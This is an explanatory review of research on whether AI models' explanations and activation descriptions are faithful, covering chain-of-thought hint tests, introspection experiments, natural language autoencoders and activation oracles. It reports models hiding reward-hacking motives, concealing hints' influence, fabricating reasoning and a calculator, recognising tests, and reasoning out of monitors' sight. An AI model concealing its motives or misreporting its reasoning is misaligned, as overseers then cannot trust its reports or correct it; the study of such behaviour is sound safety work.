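Researchers who trust mechanistic explanations can point out that interventions and predictions about new data can, in principle, distinguish between rival explanations that a description score cannot, as the example of neurons A and B shows. But in the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, partly random autoencoders worked as well as fully trained ones for editing a model's answers. A successful edit therefore shows that changing a feature is useful, but not that the network itself relies on that feature.

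In 2023, Makelov and colleagues raised the related worry that changing a chosen pattern of activations might produce the predicted behaviour by activating a dormant pathway, which the network does not normally use. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) responds that even sensible explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the examples found in practice resulted from how they trained and evaluated the method. An explanation that depends on a dormant pathway might still predict and control the model's behaviour, but it would not show how the model normally reaches its answers.

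Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) combine interventions, new data and random controls in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*. They used more than 13,000 passages rated by a language model to find components of three language models that were more active in more story-like passages. They then tested these components on 394 other passages rated by people. If the components help a model process stories, removing them should harm its predictions more in more story-like passages.

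In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between harm and story-likeness was 0.84 after removing the chosen autoencoder features, and 0.04 after removing the same number at random. Of the nine sets of components tested across the three models, eight passed. The exception was a pair of attention heads in GPT-2 that had looked relevant from their activity alone. The control could have been stricter, because features picked at random may be active much less often than the chosen ones. Even so, the test can reject an explanation, as it did for the GPT-2 heads.

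The results support the claim that these features matter more for stories than for other text. It is less certain what the features represent. Some of the features most closely associated with storytelling had existing automatic descriptions such as "punctuation and sentence endings". These features might track the rhythm of short sentences and dialogue, which is common in stories, or the descriptions might be wrong. To find out, researchers could test the features on stories with unusual punctuation and on factual text punctuated like a story.

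## Do models report how they reached their own answers?

Researchers could skip much of this testing if they could rely on a language model's own explanation of how it reached an answer. Chatbots produce explanations whenever users ask, usually in fluent and sensible English. To test whether these explanations are faithful, researchers need cases where they already know something about the computation behind the answer.

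### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The clearest case is a sum. Researchers at Anthropic traced the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59 when it answers straight away, without writing out any steps. As Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains, the model uses several paths at once:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers of roughly the right size activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92.
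- Another path finds only the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for adding that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

The model then combines the two results. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The feature for 6 and 9 works like one entry in a memorised addition table, and it is also active in text that does not look like a sum. For example, in a citation to volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, it helps the model predict the publication year, 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

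The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. But when the researchers traced the sum in that conversation, they found the same parallel paths as before.

Checking the arithmetic would not have exposed the mismatch, because carrying the 1 also gives 95. Anthropic warns that its tracing method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short prompts, so the model might do some carrying the researchers could not see. Even if it does, its explanation leaves out the paths they did see.

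### Why a false explanation need not be a lie

Anthropic suggests that the mismatch comes from training. A language model learns to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, which usually describe carrying, but it learns to add through whatever computation gets the digits right. Neither process compares the explanation with the model's activations. Developers also reward answers that people rate highly, but raters can only see whether an explanation is clear and its arithmetic correct, not whether it describes the network's computation.

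The model's explanation is a confabulation, since nothing about it suggests an intent to deceive. It resembles the answers of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who seemed to rely on general theories about what makes stockings good. Someone who had never looked inside the network would probably have guessed that it carried the 1.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) argues that training favours explanations that people find elegant and simple over explanations that are likely to be true. In one experiment, language models tried to optimise a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a processor. They could observe little of what determined the outcome, and their choices succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were correct. When they tuned the settings of a learning algorithm, they could observe more,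 and their explanations were correct 30 points more often than their choices succeeded. The explanations were coherent in both tasks.

These explanations were about outside systems, not the models' own activations, and two tasks are too few to establish a general pattern. But the results suggest that a model can write equally coherent explanations whether or not it has identified the real cause.

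Training can also reward concealment directly. Researchers outside the study team trained a version of Claude to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and penalised it for mentioning them. When Anthropic's researchers studied the model, it was reluctant to reveal this aim when asked, although internal features representing the flaws were active. A false self-report alone therefore does not show whether a model is imitating human explanations or has learned to hide something.

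### Planting a hint

Few answers are as easy to trace as a sum, so researchers usually test self-reports by planting a cause, as psychologists did with word pairs and swinging cords. They ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that favours one option. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's chain of thought acknowledges its influence and calculate

acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all changed answers.

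*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how this research developed, including a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues added biases to prompts. One bias was a pattern in the positions of the correct answers to example questions. The biases changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning did not mention them.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave six kinds of hint to two models trained to reason at length before answering. Both models usually didn't mention the hint in their reasoning. Their reasoning was also longer when they left it out, so a long, careful-looking chain of thought may still be incomplete. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

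Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, several released in late 2025 or early 2026. The models answered 498 questions, 300 from a broad set of academic exams and 198 from a harder set on graduate-level science. In nearly 36,000 attempts with a hint, the hint changed the answer 10,276 times (29%). The table gives the rates from Chen and colleagues and the lowest and highest rates Young found.

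| Model | Study | Acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Young | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Young | 89.9% |

A model's family and training method predicted its acknowledgement rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and models acknowledged only 35.5% of hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% of hints that invited them to agree with a suggested answer. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

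A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. Young interprets this as the models recognising the influence and then suppressing it, but final answers may omit the hint just because they are short summaries. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

The exact percentages are less reliable than they look. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that invited agreement, the classifiers agreed with each other barely more often than chance. Some answers may also have changed simply because the prompt was different, in which case the model would have been right not to credit the hint. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by replacing the hint with irrelevant text of the same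 length.

The experiments nevertheless show that a chain of thought can leave out an important cause, and that some models do this much less than others. They do not show whether the rest of the reasoning is true, even when a model acknowledges the hint, because the experimenter knows about only one of the causes.

### When the writing is part of the calculation

The comparison with human confabulation fails when the written reasoning helps to produce the answer. The shoppers had already chosen their stockings when the interviewer asked for a reason, and Claude had already answered 95. But a chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model takes in everything it has written so far each time it produces another word. If it writes that 17 × 6 = 102, it can use the 102 in a later step, as a person working on paper can, so the text is part of the calculation as well as a description of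 it.

Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by editing that reasoning. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes. If the answer stays the same whatever they do, the model was not relying on the text. This reliance varied substantially between tasks, so one cannot assume that a model's written reasoning is either essential or irrelevant to its answer.

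A model's written reasoning can misrepresent where an earlier step came from, even when later steps depend on that reasoning. Anthropic's researchers compared two similar-looking problems. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku found the square root of 0.64 by working out the square root of 64, as its written reasoning said. It still got 8 when the researchers changed the final answer suggested in the prompt.

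In the other problem, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. It cannot calculate that cosine directly. When the prompt suggested that the final answer was 4, the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. It then multiplied 0.8 by 5, so the number was part of its calculation, but it presented 0.8 as the result of working out the cosine. When the researchers suggested a different final answer, its reasoning led to that one instead. Without a suggested answer, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have.

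Newer models can also do more without writing anything down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, says that without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that any previously tested model could solve this way would take such a student about 6 minutes.

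OpenAI's study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without written steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes to their architecture have the same effect. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

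A chain of thought may still accurately describe what a model does, even if the model could solve the problem without it. But the less the model needs the text, the more of its computation the text can leave out without hurting performance.

### Can a model detect a change in its own activations?

There is some evidence that models can report on what happens inside them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a paper first released in 2025, proposes four conditions for a self-report to count as introspection:

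1. It is accurate.
2. It depends on the internal state that it describes, so a different state would produce a different report.
3. The model does not get it by reading its own earlier output.
4. The model registers something about the state before putting it into words, and does not merely blurt out whatever concept is most active.

The third condition rules out a model that keeps writing about the sea and then infers that it must be preoccupied with the sea.

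To control the internal state, Lindsey injected concepts into several Claude models. For the concept of capital letters, this meant recording the activations for a prompt in capitals and subtracting those for a comparison prompt. The difference is a list of numbers, v. Lindsey then added it to the model's activations, h, while the model answered a question:

new activations = h + αv,

where α sets the strength of the injection. The prompt explained that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether the model detected one.

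At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly identified the injected concept about 20% of the time. When the concept was text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting at the start of its reply, before the injection could have affected enough text to reveal the concept.

Another experiment resembles studies of choice blindness. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked about it. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended, so its answer depended partly on its earlier activations, not only on the text.

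Lindsey stresses that the ability is unreliable and that models still usually fail. The experiments can confirm that a model detected a concept and named it correctly, but they can't confirm the details it adds. For instance, Opus 4.1 may have been confabulating when it described the injected thought as "overly intense".

Two later studies of this ability had mixed results. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts. Detection worked best when models answered in the assistant role that developers train them to adopt, which suggests that the ability comes largely from that training. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with large open models. These models could detect that something unusual had happened, but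 they could not reliably identify the concept the researchers had injected and tended to name common, concrete things instead. This suggests that a model can correctly report that its activations changed while confabulating about how they changed.

Training models to describe their own decisions makes their reports more accurate. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to weigh the features of a decision by randomly chosen amounts, and the models then reported those weights accurately. For example, a model choosing between flats might have to give the rent three times as much weight as the view. Because the weights were random, the models could not have worked them out from general knowledge about what people want from a flat. This avoids the main weakness of the study by Nisbett and Bellows, in which observers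 could guess the participants' answers.

Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may be recalling facts about themselves that they stored during training, rather than observing a decision as they make it. Such recall would still be useful to someone who wanted to know how a model weighs its options, but less useful for detecting an unusual influence on a particular answer.

### What an outsider could have guessed

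Singh and colleagues argue that the evidence for introspection is weaker than it appears. They begin with privileged access, meaning that a report depends on internal states in a way nobody could work out from the input alone. Nisbett and Wilson proposed a similar test for people's reports.

Several experiments do not meet this standard. In one, researchers label sentences according to a model's activations, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could do as well or better using only the lists of numbers that represent the words before any layer has processed them, so success does not require access to the activations. In another version, the labels reflected whether a sentence described unethical behaviour. When Singh and colleagues removed the link between the labels and the sentences' meaning, the models'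 accuracy fell almost to the level achieved by always choosing the more common label.

They found the same problem in a test of how models resolve conflicting claims. A prompt might say that the capital of France is Rome, and the model had to predict how strongly its own activations favoured Paris. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Classifiers that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% and 57%. The models could therefore have done just as well without any information about their activations, though this does not prove that they used none.

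Lindsey's experiments do require privileged access, because the text is the same with and without an injection. Singh and colleagues object instead that every injection also puts the model in an unusual state, so a model that detects only that something is odd would give the same answers as one that detects an injection. To separate the two, they added a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not change its activations.

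Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's main result, but they also often reported an injection in the gaslight condition. Singh and colleagues then let the models choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and no manipulation. Llama performed close to chance and tended to choose injection, while Qwen tended to choose no manipulation. Gemma 3 27B also detected injections in the original test but failed the three-way test. The researchers could not run these tests on Lindsey's Claude models and conclude only that the evidence for introspection is insufficient.

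Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection. Everything a language model does uses its activations, even judging whether a film review is positive, but nobody calls that introspection. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some total exceeded a limit would have privileged access and might be very reliable, but it would not need to represent its own state. They reserve introspection in the strong sense for systems that do represent their own state, which is close to Lindsey's fourth condition. Lindsey accepts that the original experiments did not directly show that this condition was met.

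This stricter requirement matters more for theories of the mind than for deciding whether to trust a model's explanation. A report that reliably changed with its cause would be faithful even if its mechanism were as simple as a smoke alarm's. The gaslight result is more worrying in practice, because the models often gave the wrong cause.

### The control that would decide

To find out whether a model is describing its computation or guessing, researchers need to change the computation without changing anything an outsider can see. In the addition case, they could switch a model at random between its usual parallel paths and carrying the 1, then ask which method it had used. The question and the answer, 95, would stay the same. An outside model that read the conversation would have to guess and would be right half the time, as would a model that always claimed to have carried the 1. A model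 whose explanation depended on its own computation could do better.

The researchers would have to switch the model's method of addition while it was running, because a retrained model might simply have learned which method to report. They would also need equally noticeable interventions for both methods, and some trials where only the prompt was unusual, so that the model could not succeed by detecting that something was odd. To establish introspection in the stronger sense, they could look for a component that produces the report and check that disabling it does not affect the sum.

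Such an experiment would be difficult even for two-digit addition. Researchers would need to understand both methods well enough to swap one for the other without changing the answer, and their tracing tools still miss much of what the model computes.

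## Can a machine that puts activations into words be trusted?

Researchers can train one language model, called a verbaliser, to describe another model's activations, rather than asking the other model how it reached an answer. A verbaliser can write far more descriptions than people could, and nobody has to decide by hand what each activation means. But the verbaliser also learned from human writing what a sensible explanation sounds like, so it could produce the same kind of plausible stories that automation was supposed to remove.

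### From neuron labels to natural language autoencoders

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the labelling of individual neurons. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), a language model read the passages that most activated a neuron in GPT-2 and wrote down what they had in common. Each label was then scored on how well it predicted the neuron's activations on other text. This project, mentioned earlier, could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons.

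Bills and colleagues also warned that a good score doesn't show whether a description captures what a neuron does or something that tends to accompany it. Suppose a neuron responds to French words, and all the French in the test passages comes from recipes. The label "cooking" would score well on those passages but poorly on French newspaper articles. Tigges and colleagues' 2026 descriptions of neurons in a Qwen model passed harder tests, but they too cover one neuron at a time.

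In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a method that describes a word's whole list of activations at once. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The model they want to understand, which they call the target, stays fixed. Training repeats four steps:

1. The target reads a passage, and the researchers record its activations, h, for one word at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
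2. The verbaliser, a modified copy of the target, receives h in its prompt where a word would normally go. It writes four or five short snippets of description.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the target that stops at the same layer, reads only the description and produces its own list of numbers, ĥ.
4. The training algorithm measures the squared distance between h and ĥ, then updates both models to reduce it.

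The reconstructor learns in the ordinary way, by small corrections towards the right numbers. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. It may write several descriptions of the same activations, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely in future. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance of the activations from their mean).

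A score of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always giving the average activations, and 1 means perfect recovery. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached scores of between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective does not require readable English. When the researchers started from plain copies of the target, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. So they first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read passages of text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. A penalty then limited how far the verbaliser drifted from that style. The verbaliser therefore first learns how to explain activations from guesses by a model that had not seen the activations.

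### What the descriptions found, and what they made up

One test of the method was an auditing game using the version of Claude, mentioned earlier, that had learned to exploit flaws in its scoring system and hide this. Automated auditors had to find the motive behind odd behaviour such as adding chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with the new tool succeeded 12–15% of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors without it, even with other interpretability tools. That is a large improvement, but the auditors still failed in most attempts.

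Anthropic also used the method to look for signs of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed such signs in 16% of cases, although the model never mentioned a test in its own writing. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

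These percentages are best used for comparing one setting with another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 words from each response and counted the whole transcript if at least one of the 50 descriptions mentioned being tested, so the percentage depends on how many words are sampled. The measure can also flag a transcript because of its topic. It flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, and both were about designing evaluations. It can also miss awareness of being tested. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the descriptions showed less awareness than the model's own written reasoning, probably because the 50 sampled words rarely included the relevant ones.

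The researchers checked the measure by changing things that should affect whether the model suspects a test. Adding a pattern of activations associated with being tested made the descriptions mention tests more often, and subtracting it made them mention tests less often. Rewriting the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the descriptions track some real difference between tests and ordinary use, but object that the difference need not be a belief about being tested. Activations that encoded only that a prompt looked artificial, or had the format of an exam, would respond to the same changes. This matters because a belief about being tested may change how a model behaves, while detecting an odd format may not.

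Many of the claims in the descriptions are false. One description for a rhyme about a carrot quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the prompt. Another, for a passage about Korean history, named a historical source that the passage did not mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. The text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims about particular people or things, and 24% of claims about details.

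Autoencoders for smaller models do worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four that Anthropic released for open models and found that 76–93% of their claims had no support in the source text or contradicted it. This slightly exaggerates the problem, because a correct claim about what the model was planning to write might have no support in the text it had read so far. But that doesn't explain the contradicted claims or the invented quotations.

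The same descriptions were still informative. Another model, given only a description, picked the passage's real continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But when Lek and colleagues retrained the method on three open models, false claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved, so descriptions can become more useful and less accurate at the same time.

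### Does good reconstruction guarantee a true description?

Training rewards the verbaliser when a second model, the reconstructor, can recover the activations from the verbaliser's text. Because the two models train together, they could develop a private code without anyone intending it, and the text could then mislead human readers. In the same way, two spies might agree that "my aunt has a cold" means "the meeting is off", and anyone else who read the message would form a false belief about the aunt.

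Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling the order of their points, and translating them into French before the reconstructor received them. If the information were in odd word choices or punctuation, these changes should have made reconstruction far less accurate. Accuracy fell only slightly, and the gap between the original and rewritten descriptions did not widen during training. Accuracy fell much more when they condensed a description to two or three sentences or removed contradictions, but those changes also remove information.

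This is good evidence against a code in the wording, but weaker evidence against a code like the spies', because paraphrasing "my aunt has a cold" keeps the claim that the aunt is ill. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, looked for this second kind of code using short stories generated from a template, so that the truth of every claim was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbaliser came to make false statements that the reconstructor relied on. A reconstructor that had never trained with that verbaliser relied on far fewer of these false statements (8–23%, down from 53–89%) but still relied on the true ones.

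These were toy models, and nobody has shown that the Claude autoencoders use such codes. But *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a related result for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model. A reconstructor gained more from a verbaliser's descriptions if the two had trained together than if the reconstructor came from a different family of autoencoders.

A simpler problem is that reconstruction may hardly depend on the details. Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims from the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B with false alternatives, one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes made reconstruction noticeably worse. The test is not very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. Still, if changing a name or a number barely affects the reward, training does little to make those details correct.

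The Alignment Forum post describes a more extreme experiment on the same model, in which researchers asked Claude to write false statements for the initial training instead of sensible guesses. The resulting autoencoder eventually explained 68% of the variance in the activations, compared with 70% for one trained normally, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even with normal training, only 7.6% of the autoencoder's claims were plausible by the end, down from 21% before reinforcement learning.

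The almost entirely false description was probably so useful to the reconstructor partly because Claude kept quoting the last word of each passage correctly, even when told to make everything up. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's normal guesses, which deals with that last word, reached 67%. False statements may also reflect some of the passage's real theme.

In another experiment, the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every one of Claude's guesses. The verbaliser learned to repeat this, then dropped it completely within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The sentence took up space and was the same for every activation, so it could not help the reconstructor. Training therefore removes some falsehoods because they don't help the reconstructor, but it can keep ones that do.

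The objective can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues show this for activations scaled to a length of 1, as they are in this method. If μ is the average of all the activations that fit a description, then even the best possible reconstructor has an expected squared error of

2 − 2 × (length of μ).

Suppose the activations are equally likely to point up, down, left or right. Their average is zero, so the error is 2. The description "left or right" is true and rules out half the possibilities, but the average of left and right is also zero, so the error is still 2 and the verbaliser gets no reward for that description.

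Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activations along with the description and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy points somewhere between right and up, the description "left or right" now helps because it rules out up. In three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in false claims. But it still rewards any description that helps recover the activations, whether or not its claims are true.

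Another remedy is to reward the verbaliser directly for making true claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a language model check claims against the source text during the last 50 steps of training. The verbaliser then made substantially fewer false claims about the text. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The language model can also check only what is in the text, so a verbaliser might learn to describe the text well without describing the target's computation any better.

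### Editing a description to change the behaviour

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions have anything to do with what the target does next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". At the end of that line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference to the target's activations:

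new activations = h + s × (ĥ for the edited text − ĥ for the original text),

where s sets the strength of the change. With a strong enough push, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house", though the intervention worked only about half the time.

Putting "mouse" into the description may simply have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the prompt included a line of code showing that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number. When the researchers edited the description so that even numbers were penalised, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change to its activations.

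This shows that the edited part of the description corresponds to something that affects the answer, but not that the model believed it would be rewarded. Šekrst and Geld point out that the edit may act like a new instruction in the prompt, which the model would follow whatever the original activations represented. The test also covers only the claims that someone edits, and other claims in the same description may be false. The description of the couplet correctly mentioned a rabbit but also included a made-up white jacket.

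### Reading the activations or guessing from the text

Researchers may learn nothing new even from a true description, because the verbaliser might have recovered the passage from the activations and described that, or answered from its own general knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two earlier methods for this problem. Patchscopes inserts activations into an ordinary copy of the model, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) first trains the copy to answer questions about activations.

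Li and colleagues began with a benchmark that researchers had used to show that these methods work. For example, the target might process a text about the United States, and the verbaliser had to name the country's currency. As a control, they gave the same question to a model that received the original text but no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers across six kinds of question.

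| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Reading the target model's activations gave no advantage on average. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. This did about as well as LIT on most of the questions, which shows that the activations contain enough of the text for a verbaliser to answer by reconstructing it.

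They then made the target and the verbaliser know different things. They invented people with a country, a favourite food and other attributes, and trained only the target on their biographies. In one version, the attributes fitted the names, so a reader could guess that someone with a Spanish-sounding name came from a Spanish-speaking country. In a second version, they shuffled the attributes. In a third, the names and attributes were both made up. These are the results for the question about a person's country:

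| Biographies | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 72% | 36% |
| Attributes shuffled | 3% | 2% |
| Everything made up | 0% | 0% |

The verbaliser did well only when it could have guessed. When it read activations from the target trained on shuffled biographies, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. Li and colleagues also reversed the arrangement by training the verbaliser, but not the target, on the made-up people. A faithful verbaliser should then have scored zero, but LIT got 12–45% right, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses among ten or fewer options, but those wouldn't have come from the target's activations either.

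These experiments involved small models and did not include natural language autoencoders. Another possible explanation for the failures on shuffled biographies is that the facts were not in the activations the verbaliser read. A model can store a fact without retrieving it every time it processes a name.

Still, the critique may apply to Anthropic's auditing game, where the verbaliser started as a copy of the target model. The target had a hidden motive and had been trained on documents about a made-up Oxford study of flaws in scoring systems. Some of the verbaliser's descriptions named the study. That detail may have come from the target's activations or from the verbaliser's own weights. Either source would help an auditor, but only the first would show that the target was using the idea at that moment.

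### Activation Oracles and the replies

The most direct reply to Li and colleagues' critique, an earlier version of which had already appeared, comes from Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*. An Activation Oracle is a verbaliser that answers whatever question a researcher asks about a set of activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the activations. To insert an activation v, they scale it to the length of the oracle's own activation, h, at that position and add it:

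new h = h + (length of h) × v ÷ (length of v).

The researchers built their own set of shuffled biographies. They trained the oracle only on the original model, then had it read the activations of a copy that had learned the biographies, so the oracle could not have learned the answers in training. For open models, oracles answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbaliser. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they answered 35% correctly.

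A second test used models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The prompt didn't contain the word, and the oracle hadn't been trained on these models, so the test provides the kind of control that Li and colleagues asked for. It shows that a verbaliser can extract information from activations that it could not have got any other way, but also that it usually fails to do so. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that oracles often answer wrongly and do not express uncertainty.

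Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the released oracles on new tasks and found the results mostly disappointing. In one experiment, a model solved problems that either included all the necessary information or left some out. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that could occur in either case, and asked the oracle whether information was missing. An oracle that read the model's situation rather than just the words should have given different answers in the two cases, but it gave the same answer in both for 53 of the 54 phrases.

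They also asked an oracle for Qwen3 whether the model was withholding facts about subjects censored in China. The oracle seemed to reveal such facts, but it sometimes revealed more when it received no activations. It had started as a copy of Qwen3, so it already contained the facts, and its training seems to have loosened the censorship.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), which Karvonen and Nanda both co-wrote, argues that part of this criticism comes from how the answers were scored. The Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On one test for whether a model was flattering its user, an oracle was right only 50% of the time, the same as chance. But when one flattering case and one honest case were picked at random, the oracle gave "Yes" a higher probability in the flattering case 83% of the time. This answers only part of the criticism,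 because Jakkli and colleagues had used the same ranking measure in their own flattery test and got only 60%, and it has no bearing on the 53 identical answers.

Bauer and colleagues improved the oracles with better training questions and activations from several layers, but they report that oracles still hallucinate frequently. One simple precaution is to ask the same question ten times and check whether the answers agree. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of the ten answers agreed, they were right 94.3% of the time, but this happened in only 19.4% of cases.

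Repetition helps with random mistakes but cannot catch consistent ones. Jakkli and colleagues saw an oracle suggest the numbers 10 and 12 for every arithmetic problem they gave it, including one whose answer was −8,369. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring words, which they found are more often true, but a consistent mistake by the verbaliser would recur too.

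A question put to an oracle can also suggest an answer, just as an interviewer's question can prompt a person to confabulate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed their own oracles' scores by up to 10 percentage points. They prefer autoencoders for open-ended investigations because no question steers the description.

### Turning a description into evidence

A description is evidence about a model to the extent that it would have changed if the model's computation had. The simplest control is to give the original text to a capable model that cannot see the activations. Bazzani and Mossing did this with an improved set of tests in which Qwen3-8B had to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period, or the native language of someone writing in English. For nearly every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read an autoencoder's descriptions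 than when it read the text itself. The descriptions therefore contained information that the model could not state when simply asked.

That is better than the older methods' results in Li and colleagues' benchmark, but it depends on which model reads the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate from the text alone. Someone auditing a small model could therefore ask a larger one, but this isn't possible when auditing the strongest model available.

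A harder test is whether descriptions help predict what a model will do. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising behaviour from ordinary use and edited the prompts to find its causes. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed two misleading variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30. They also asked another model to predict whether edits like this would change the behaviour. It predicted no better with Activation Oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than from the conversation alone.

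This negative result is strong because the team included inventors of both Activation Oracles and natural language autoencoders, and tried hard to make the tools work. The descriptions often mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But among the edits that changed the behaviour, only 0.6% of the autoencoder's descriptions stated that this part of the prompt caused it. Even a fully correct list of what is active in a network does not by itself explain why the network did something.

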